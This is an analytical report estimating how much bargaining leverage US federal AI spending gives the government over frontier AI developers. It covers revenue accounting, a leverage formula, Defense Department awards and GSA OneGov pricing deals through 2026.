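# Federal AI spending and frontier developers' revenues: how much leverage the US government has as a customer

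## How to measure a customer's leverage over an AI developer

The US federal government buys artificial intelligence from the same companies that sell it to everyone else. The most important sellers are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These are chiefly Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Some people who want these companies to test and release their models more carefully propose that the government buy only from developers that accept certain conditions, such as sharing safety test results or holding back a model until the tests are complete. A buyer can set such terms without a new law, but the seller can refuse them and lose the sale.

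Whether the threat works depends on how much the sale is worth to the developer. Suppose federal agencies supply about 1% of a developer's revenue. They can often get the company to change how it builds its product if the change is cheap. If the change is expensive, the 1% will not be enough by itself, and the outcome will depend on how the developer's other customers react.

### Counting federal revenue

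Even the 1% is hard to establish, because agencies get AI in several ways. An agency can sign a contract with the developer. It can also go through a reseller or a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, with the model as one of many services on a single bill. Or it can buy software from a contractor that has built the model into it, in which case the contractor pays the developer. Anthropic sells directly and through cloud platforms, software companies and consulting firms, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* mentions government deployments among Claude's uses and notes that the model is available on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for public agencies.

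Federal spending records list the developer, and the developer's accounts list the government, only when an agency contracts with the developer directly. When an agency buys through a reseller, the spending records list the reseller instead. When it buys a contractor's product that uses the developer's model, the developer may not know which agency is using the model. Adding up recorded federal payments to developers will therefore miss some of their federal revenue.

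Adding up announced contract values overstates government spending. The announced figure is usually the contract ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay, and a payment is money it has handed over. An agency might sign an agreement with a ceiling of $100 million, obligate $15 million for a first order and pay $6 million of that by the end of the year. The $200 million attached to each of the Defense Department's 2025 awards was a ceiling. (The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.) BDO's *Revenue Recognition Under ASC 606*, a guide for government contractors, lists the unfunded portions of federal contracts among the risks in deciding what revenue to record.

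AI developers' revenue is usually reported as annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. For companies growing as fast as these, the result is far above their revenue in any year so far. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, but the company recorded $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

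The choice of denominator greatly changes the federal share of a developer's revenue. A hypothetical $100 million of federal revenue would be 2.2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 0.3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and 0.13% of its run rate. The federal share is revenue from federal agencies divided by total revenue over the same period, so dividing one year's contract by the next year's run rate will understate it. The same $100 million would be a much larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts xAI's run rate in late 2025, before SpaceX acquired it, below $1 billion a year, so $100 million would have been more than a tenth of its revenue.

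A run rate also doesn't guarantee future income. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, according to the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, according to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded.

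### Gross and net revenue

The federal share of revenue is also hard to compare across developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. That share is 20% for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Decoder, so a $100 sale there adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue.

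Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal, which is responsible to the customer for delivering the product, or an agent, which takes a cut of someone else's sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), points out that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are.

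Counting partner sales in full can add billions of dollars to a developer's reported revenue. In the spring of 2026, a person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that it would add $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue. By the autumn, the difference had grown to about $20 billion. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion by its own method, and that the widely reported $70 billion was an attempt to restate it by Anthropic's method for investors. Moving Anthropic to net accounting would have a smaller effect. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that the change would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%.

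Mixing the two methods can misstate the federal share. Suppose agencies spend $50 million a year on OpenAI's models through Azure. Dividing that by OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue gives 0.1%. But OpenAI would record only $10 million of the spending, so the federal share of the revenue on its books would be 0.02%. One good reason to measure leverage in profit is that the developer's profit excludes the money a cloud provider keeps under either method.

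### The leverage test

Let *F* be the developer's yearly revenue from the federal government and *m* the profit margin on it, so that *mF* is the yearly profit from federal sales. Let *S* be spillover: the profit the developer would lose from its other customers if it fell out with the government. *S* is negative if the quarrel would win it customers. Let *C* be the yearly cost of meeting the government's condition. Refusing costs *mF* + *S*, and on money alone the developer accepts if

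*C* < *mF* + *S*.

Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year and gets 1% of it, or $100 million, from the government. At a 50% margin, federal sales bring in $50 million of profit a year. If the government asks the company to share its safety-test results, the staff time costs $5 million a year. The government might instead ask it to delay its next model by two months. If the company expects that model to add $3 billion a year in sales, the delay costs $500 million in sales, or $250 million in profit at the same margin.

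| How other customers react to a refusal | Cost of refusing (*mF* + *S*) | Share test results (*C* = $5 million) | Delay the release (*C* = $250 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction (*S* = 0) | $50 million | Accept | Refuse |
| Some leave (*S* = $300 million) | $350 million | Accept | Accept |
| Some are won over (*S* = −$60 million) | −$10 million | Refuse | Refuse |

If other customers don't react, the government's $50 million is enough to obtain the test results, and also enough to obtain a delay of about twelve days. But it has to cover the combined cost of all the government's conditions. Twenty requests at $5 million each would cost the company $100 million, more than the federal business is worth.

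Even a small spillover can change the answer in both of the other rows. In the last row, a 1.2% gain in commercial sales is enough to make refusal profitable, however little it would cost to comply with the condition. Developers treat the risk of spillover as real. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned prospective investors that its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. A prospectus has to list what might go wrong, so the warning doesn't measure what Anthropic lost. *S* is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because nobody records sales that did not happen.

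The margin, *m*, is also hard to measure. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 33%. Kahn reported that Anthropic had $16.28 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion in costs of serving customers in the first half of 2026, a gross margin of about 85%. Yet its operating margin, which also subtracts research and other spending, was only 15% in the third quarter, even with stock-based pay and some charitable contributions left out. The test should subtract only the costs that would disappear if the customer left. These include serving costs but not training costs, so *m* should be closer to the gross margin. For sales through cloud partners, 85% is still too high, because Anthropic counts the partners' cuts separately, as sales and marketing.

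Business conditions also affect *m*, so the same federal contract would give the government more leverage over a struggling developer than over a booming one. A developer short of computing power loses very little when federal users leave, because it can give their capacity to someone else. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Sacra, it spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term computing. But Anthropic has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it owes however little its customers use, as Kahn noted. If a slump left that capacity idle, nearly every dollar of lost revenue would be a dollar of lost profit.

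The cost of a condition, *C*, depends on how much of the developer's business it covers. A developer may be able to satisfy the government with a separate version built or configured for federal users. That can make *C* much smaller and acceptance more likely, but it leaves the commercial product unchanged, so a developer that accepts a condition has not necessarily changed how it trains or releases its models.

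The companies also weigh things other than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Such a company may refuse a condition even when accepting it is the better financial choice under the test, or accept a costly one that it believes in. The test still shows what each choice costs, which is useful even when the company decides on other grounds.

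### What a valuation adds

Commentators often compare a federal contract with a developer's valuation, which is misleading because it sets a single year's income against a price for all the income investors expect the company ever to earn. For example, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its initial public offering in November 2026. A $100 million contract is less than 0.01% of that.

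At the offering, Anthropic's value was about 19 times its annualized revenue. If investors kept to that multiple, permanently losing $100 million a year in revenue would take about $1.9 billion off the company's value. That is 0.13% of the total, exactly the contract's share of annualized revenue, so the valuation adds no information as long as the multiple holds.

A customer has more leverage when losing its contract would change what investors expect. A textbook formula puts a company's value at *E*/(*r* − *g*), where *E* is next year's profit, *r* is the yearly return investors demand and *g* is the rate at which they expect profit to grow. Mercer's *FedEx & the U.S. Postal Service* describes an appraisal of a company that depended heavily on one customer. The appraisers raised *r* to allow for the risk, which lowered the value. A fall in *g* lowers the value as much as an equal rise in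 *r*. With a profit of $1 billion, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6%, a company is worth $25 billion. Losing 1% of its profit reduces that value by $250 million, while a fall in expected growth from 6% to 5% reduces it by $5 billion. Nobody expects an AI developer to grow steadily for ever, as the formula assumes, but the relative sizes of the two losses would be similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* noted in June 2026 that Anthropic's valuation, then $965 billion, already assumed continued very rapid growth.

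A lost federal contract could do that kind of damage if investors took it as a sign that other customers would follow. The damage would then be the same spillover, spread over future years, so anyone applying the test should not count it twice.

A high valuation also makes it easier to raise money, which helps a developer withstand a dispute with a customer. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in the offering, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). A company with that much cash can afford to lose a $100 million customer for many years, though doing so may not be wise.

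### The 10% disclosure rule

Accountants conventionally use 10% of revenue as the mark of dependence on one customer. US accounting standards require a public company to disclose when a single customer supplies at least that share, and how much, though it need not name the customer. The whole federal government counts as one customer under this rule. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the same 10% threshold for deciding which parts of a business a company must report separately.

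Anthropic's accounts illustrate the rule. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a Reuters report. Sacra notes that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026. A tenth of Anthropic's revenue for those months is $3.3 billion, so the accounts could have omitted a very large federal customer.

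The threshold helps investors identify customers to examine, but it does not mark the point at which a customer gains control. Dependence on the government may also differ from dependence on a company. *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability* (2020), a study in *The Accounting Review*, found that firms' profitability rises with the concentration of major government customers and falls with that of major corporate ones. The study attributes this difference to how each type of customer affects uncertainty about demand. A government that buys steadily may thus be worth more to a supplier than its share of revenue suggests. But the finding concerns major customers, and a customer that supplies 1% of revenue is far too small to count as one.

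## The Defense Department's 2025 awards to four developers

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the military, made the awards. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the department obligated only about $2 million to each company at signing, and the rest does not appear in public spending records.

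### What the department bought

OpenAI's award came on June 16 and the other three on July 14. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), in which a model would carry out a series of tasks instead of only answering questions. For example, a chatbot can recommend hotels for a vacation, while an agent can also book one (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*). OpenAI was to explore uses such as analyzing data on the department's purchases and defending against cyberattacks (GovConWire, *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*). Google's award covered cloud services as well as AI (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*).

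Each award was a prototype other transaction agreement. The department uses these agreements to pay for research and early versions of new technology without following all the rules for ordinary contracts, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains. The department can try a product on a small scale before deciding whether to buy more.

The developers also earned money from the military outside the four agreements, because the department had other ways to get commercial models. CDAO was already offering many of the latest models to headquarters staff through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage's software. It had also built models into data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and operations.

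CDAO's announcement mentions no conditions on how the companies train or release their models. But OpenAI said its contract required the department to follow OpenAI's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

### Ceilings and obligations

The Department of War's June 2025 contract notice for OpenAI lists a value of $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated at signing. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two figures for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which appears where CDAO's release has xAI. The department had therefore committed about $8 million of the possible $800 million, or 1%. It would pay the full amount only if CDAO exercised every option on all four contracts, which Breaking Defense noted was not guaranteed.

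HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending data, has an entry for each of the four agreements. OpenAI's entry, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2.0 million obligated when the department last changed it, on March 31, 2026. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its maximum value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Anthropic's entry, *HQ08832590014*, also shows $1,999,998 obligated, but it dates from August 2025. The entries for Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) show the same maximum. None of the four entries lists a maximum value of $200 million.

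The department may have spent more than these records show. It could have bought further work under separate agreements or through contractors, and public records may leave out classified purchases. But the $200 million is a hundred times the recorded spending, so counting it all as income would greatly overstate what the records support.

Sources also differ on how long the agreements were to last. In its contract notices, the Defense Department estimated that work would finish in July 2026, about a year after signing, while Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement. Spending records now show two-year terms for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over two years, each ceiling averages $100 million a year.

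### The awards compared with revenue

Receiving $100 million a year would have mattered more to some developers than to others. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than $400 billion in revenue for 2025. The table compares these figures, and those already given for Anthropic and xAI, with the yearly ceiling and the roughly $2 million the department obligated.

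| Developer | Revenue | $100 million as a share | $2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Below $1 billion (annualized, late 2025) | Over 10% | Over 0.2% |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion (2025) | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualized, June 2025) | 1% | 0.02% |
| Google (Alphabet) | Over $400 billion (2025) | Under 0.03% | Under 0.001% |

The full ceiling would have been a major source of revenue only for xAI. It was small for the other three even at the time, and TechSpot expected the award to add very little to OpenAI's finances.

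The shares have since fallen sharply. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 (about $15 million a day) to $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 (about $184 million a day), according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. When Anthropic signed its agreement, the two-year ceiling equaled roughly 13 days of its sales. A year later, the ceiling equaled about 26 hours of sales, and the $2 million that the department had obligated equaled about 16 minutes.

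The leverage test gives a similar result. At Anthropic's gross margin of about 85%, the full ceiling would have yielded up to $85 million in profit a year, enough to pay for sharing safety-test results but not for a long delay to an important model. The obligated money, spread over two years, would have yielded about $850,000 a year. For that amount alone, a developer would have refused even the $5 million condition in the earlier example. But a developer would base its decision on the orders it expected, and in 2025 it had reason to expect more than the $2 million obligated.

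### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. The first model on it was Google's Gemini for Government, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The department planned to offer the platform to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and to add models from the other three award winners soon afterward. It did not add ChatGPT and Grok until August 31, 2026, and a dispute over the terms of use kept Claude off the platform, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Both new models are government versions that the department has cleared for sensitive unclassified information, according to Jamison's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield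 AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026).

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, when Gemini was still the only one of the four developers' models on it, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). But a user who asks an occasional question needs far less computing than one who runs agents all day. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said in September that GenAI.mil didn't let staff build agents or connect the models to their email. The official paid for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The department, however, said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

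If the department paid $20 a month for each of 3 million people, whether or not they used the platform, it would spend $720 million a year. If all of that went to OpenAI, it would be 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue of $50 billion in late 2026. But three developers now share the platform, and a buyer of 3 million subscriptions would expect a discount.

Anthropic's models were the first of the four developers' models to reach the department's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. Early in 2026, as its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis, the department made agreements with OpenAI and xAI for classified use. OpenAI published an account of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported xAI's.

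On May 1 the department announced a larger group of agreements to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks "for lawful operational use". The eight companies were SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Three are frontier developers in the sense used here, and most of the rest sell chips or cloud computing. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives no value for any of the agreements. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the department didn't tell reporters whether all eight already had permission to operate on those networks.

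The agreements gave the department more choice of suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for its technology, said in May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". By September, Vincent reported, Michael estimated that the move of classified systems away from Anthropic was about 90% complete. He also said that military users of Maven were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

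Having several suppliers makes it easier for the department to carry out a threat to drop one of them, but it also gives each supplier a smaller part of the business and therefore less to lose. If the department buys from three developers, the sale it threatens to withhold may be only a third as large as it would be with a single supplier.

### The department's AI budget

Descriptions of the military's AI budget often include tens of billions of dollars that could never go to a model developer. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the department requested $13.4 billion under a new heading for autonomy. Most of it was for drones and other vehicles, according to a breakdown by MeriTalk, which nevertheless described the total as money for autonomy and AI systems: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels at sea, $734 million for underwater systems and $210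 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software and for making the systems work together. Only $200 million, or 1.5% of the total, was specifically for AI and automation technology. The money was also scattered across the budget. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports on an analysis that required searching the budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" to find it.

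The fiscal 2027 request is much larger and separates AI from autonomy more clearly. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the systems that share information and orders among the military services. It lists a separate $54.0 billion for drones and other autonomous systems.

| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | What it mainly buys |
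|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $46.0 billion | Government-owned data centers and computers |
| Applying AI | $6.8 billion | Adding department-built and commercial AI to military and office systems |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Command-and-control software |
| AI research | $2.2 billion | New techniques and capabilities |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Drones and other uncrewed vehicles |

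The Overview Book gives the AI Arsenal's cost as $46.0 billion over several years, nearly four-fifths of the $58.5 billion. The money would pay for secure buildings, AI chips and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, which gives the cost as $29.5 billion. The Arsenal request and much of the drone money depend on Congress passing a separate spending bill.

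Some of the $6.8 billion for applying AI could go to frontier models, but the Overview Book doesn't give the amount. It groups commercial products with the department's own, and connecting a model to a military system can cost more than the model. If three frontier developers split a tenth of the money equally, each would get about $227 million a year. That is more than twice the yearly ceiling of a 2025 award, but less than half a percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

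The department would have to spend most or all of the $6.8 billion on one of the largest developers to become a major customer of that company. A tenth of OpenAI's annualized revenue is $5 billion, and a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is $6.8 billion.

Some of the Maven money may also reach developers, because Maven uses their models. The 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more military users access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*. Palantir would receive that money first, and the developers' share would depend on Palantir's contracts with them.

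### Whether the awards led to larger contracts

The companies had reasons beyond the first $2 million to want the 2025 awards. An award could lead to larger sales across the government, which would raise the federal revenue a developer stood to lose by refusing a later condition. It could also reassure private customers, some of whom might leave if the developer lost it. In either case, the department would have had more leverage than its payments suggest.

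The companies' announcements fit the first of these reasons. OpenAI used its award to introduce OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work for public agencies under one name (OpenAI, 2025). xAI announced its award together with a government version of Grok and said every federal agency could now buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Anthropic said it hoped to work more closely with the rest of the department.

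Three of the four companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, got more access: all are on GenAI.mil and have agreements for classified networks. It is harder to say whether they also got much more money, because the values of the classified agreements weren't published and the values that are public are small. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year agreement worth $3.5 million for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. The command obligated the full amount, which is more than was committed to OpenAI under its better-known 2025 award.

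Google won a larger order in September 2025, when the Army bought cloud services from it. SAM Daily's *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025) lists the award at $46.8 million, while HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214* lists the same order at up to $3.7 million. The two figures may cover different periods or options. The order is not good evidence that the CDAO award led to bigger sales, because it was for cloud computing and came under a contract Google had held since 2022.

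Most large federal AI contracts go to companies other than frontier developers. Dawson, Denford and Desouza found in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. The leading vendors were Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which are software suppliers, contractors or research organizations that work closely with the government. Some of their products may use frontier models, so developers probably get part of this money indirectly. Agencies had obligated about 8% of the potential value of all AI contracts, compared with the 1% that CDAO obligated at signing on its four awards.

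The second reason, that federal work reassures private customers, is plausible but difficult to test. A 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis suggested that government contracts could help OpenAI attract large corporations, which often take sensitive public work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. But corporate customers evidently didn't need the department's approval to buy Claude in large amounts. The department excluded Anthropic in early 2026, and the company's revenue in the third quarter of that year was still about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the department's approval, or it might have won some customers because of the dispute, and total revenue can't separate these effects.

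## The one-dollar deals for civilian agencies and what replaced them

In August 2025, a few weeks after the last of the Defense Department's $200 million awards, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, began negotiating token prices for some of the same products for civilian agencies. ChatGPT and Claude were each priced at $1 per agency, and Gemini and Grok later became available for less than 50 cents. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their $1 prices with discounts on usage in the autumn of 2026, so civilian agencies have only just started paying these two companies enough for the government to gain leverage by withholding the money.

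### How OneGov works

The deals are part of OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating one price for all federal agencies. Agencies used to sign separate contracts for the same software, often at different prices. Under OneGov, GSA agrees on a price and standard terms with the manufacturer, and any agency can order at that price, usually through a reseller. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes this as the government "acting as one buyer", with more than $100 billion in yearly technology spending. But each agency still decides what to order, and must collect quotes and follow the usual competition rules.

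GSA (2025) announced the one-dollar ChatGPT deal on August 6, 2025. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced the Claude deal, which covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Both deals were to last a year, and OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, according to MeriTalk. Google later offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency for 12 months. xAI offered Grok at $0.42 for 18 months, ending in March 2027, and promised engineers to help agencies set it up, GSA said.

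GSA's lists are inconsistent about whether some of these prices were per agency or per user, but the revenue is small either way. In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. At $1 an order, that is about $120. By GSA's count, 3.5 million federal employees now have access to AI tools. Charging $1 a year for each of them would raise $3.5 million, or 0.007% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion.

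The government paid so little under these deals that developers had almost no revenue to lose, so *F* in the leverage test was close to zero. Developers probably lost money on the deals, because answering questions takes computing power. If each of a million federal users cost a developer $2 a month to serve, the developer would lose $24 million a year on them, and would save that money if the government stopped being a customer.

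The developers could still earn more from agencies. A purchasing guide from Carahsoft, a reseller, lists extras that agencies could buy on top of the $1 ChatGPT subscription, including credits for advanced models and support from OpenAI's staff. xAI's agreement let agencies upgrade to paid subscriptions with higher usage limits. Unless agencies bought far more than they had ordered so far, revenue from these options would have been small compared with the companies' commercial sales.

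### What the sellers gained

The sellers gave up revenue in 2025 for a better chance of earning it later, and they gained users first. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, and OpenAI counted more than a million users in federal, state and local government by August 2026.

The sellers also got an easier way to sell to agencies. In the same month as the first deals, GSA put Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on its Multiple Award Schedule, a standing contract through which agencies buy from approved suppliers. GSA told AI companies that a place on the schedule offered "a trusted path into the federal marketplace".

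Security approvals are another part of that path. Cloud services need authorization under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program, though GSA's guidance lets agencies consider products still going through the process. The $1 deals did not confer approval, but they gave developers more reason to pay for it, since a developer can spread the cost over every agency that later buys. Claude for Government already met the program's "High" standard when its deal began, and by October 2026, a version of Claude with most of the commercial product's coding and agent features had High authorization.

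The companies' most valuable gain may have been a stronger bargaining position when prices rose. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies bear the real costs of such deals after the promotion ends. By then an agency has built months of work around the product, so switching would disrupt that work and require paying for a replacement. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She also noted that federal purchasing rules warn against entry prices set below cost.

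HHS provides some evidence for this. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department gave notice that it would buy Claude without competition while it prepared a competitive purchase. The award would run for six months after the $1 price ended, according to FedScoop. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and that the services it described were fairly general.

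HHS had managed without Claude earlier that year. It shut off access after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini. Switching was possible, but the department evidently preferred not to do it again. A developer will take an agency's threat to leave less seriously if leaving would also hurt the agency, but the leverage test measures only what the developer would lose.

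### The renewals of 2026

The nominal prices for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI was the first of the three companies to agree on new terms. From October 1, agencies get 50% off usage, with no minimum spend. OpenAI bills usage by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. It also waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

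Anthropic kept its $1 price for another month, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. On October 27 it agreed to a 40% discount, again on usage and with no minimum. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title uses the agency's new term for AI, "super intelligence", gave these terms in late November:

| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 |
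|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

By then, Gemini's price had remained in effect past two end dates, September 30 and November 15. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA had also begun charging for USAi, its own platform for using AI models. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

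Anthropic's new agreement came eight months after GSA ended its first one. On February 27, 2026, GSA terminated the $1 deal and removed Anthropic from both USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A federal court paused the president's order on March 26, and GSA announced in early April that it was restoring Anthropic to its previous status. On May 1, GSA's *OneGov IT* page still had no entry for Claude, but by August 17 it listed Claude again, at $1 until the end of September.

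### Civilian spending and use

Nobody publishes a reliable total for what civilian agencies spend on frontier models. The best starting point is Dawson, Denford and Desouza's count of federal AI contracts, in which agencies outside the Defense Department account for only about $1 billion of potential value. The government as a whole had obligated 8% of its contracts' potential value. At that rate, the civilian agencies would have committed about $80 million, although their actual percentage could be much higher.

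The contract count also leaves out models that agencies use inside other products. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its cybersecurity center used Claude through software from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud.

GSA publishes savings rather than spending. When it announced the new OpenAI deal, it said OneGov's AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion by September 2026, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. If GSA measured savings against list prices, as sellers usually do, the $1.4 billion is what agencies would have paid for everything they received at full price. At those prices, many would have bought less, or nothing. Even if agencies had paid OpenAI the whole $1.4 billion in one year, it would have been 2.8% of the company's annualized revenue.

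Anthropic's estimate of future savings gives a better idea of the sales it may expect. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) put the savings from the new 40% discount at $1 billion, which implies that governments would pay $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. Over the agreement's roughly 26 months, that is about $700 million a year, or about 0.9% of Anthropic's $80 billion in annualized revenue. The estimate may be generous, since it appeared in a sales announcement. It may also include state and local customers, whose business federal officials can't withdraw.

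At an 85% gross margin, $700 million in sales would yield about $600 million in gross profit, far more than any of the 2025 defense awards. That would easily cover the cost of sharing safety-test results. In the earlier example, delaying a model by two months cost the company profit equal to 2.5% of its revenue. For Anthropic, that percentage would be $2 billion, so federal profit alone still would not cover the loss from such a delay.

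Figures on use are also hard to interpret. The 3.5 million employees with access exceed the civilian workforce, so the number must include military staff or count some people more than once. It also covers every AI product in the program, including Microsoft's Copilot, which some agencies could get free for a year. Access doesn't show use either, since an agency can open accounts for everyone when only a few hundred people log in. Anthropic reported that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, but didn't give the starting level. It also counted about 500 federal, state and local organizations as users, but a single order might cover a small office or an entire department.

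### A subscription for every civilian employee

Since the records are so incomplete, it helps to estimate how large civilian sales could plausibly become. The federal government has about 2 million civilian employees, excluding the Postal Service. If each had a ChatGPT subscription at OpenAI's usual license fee of $15 a month, the total cost would be $360 million a year. A 50% discount would reduce it to $180 million, or 0.36% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. At the company's gross margin of 33%, OpenAI would make about $60 million in gross profit.

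Doubling the list price to $30 a month would raise the share only to 0.7%. The example also overstates the government's importance as a customer, because it assumes that OpenAI supplies every civilian employee and its competitors supply none.

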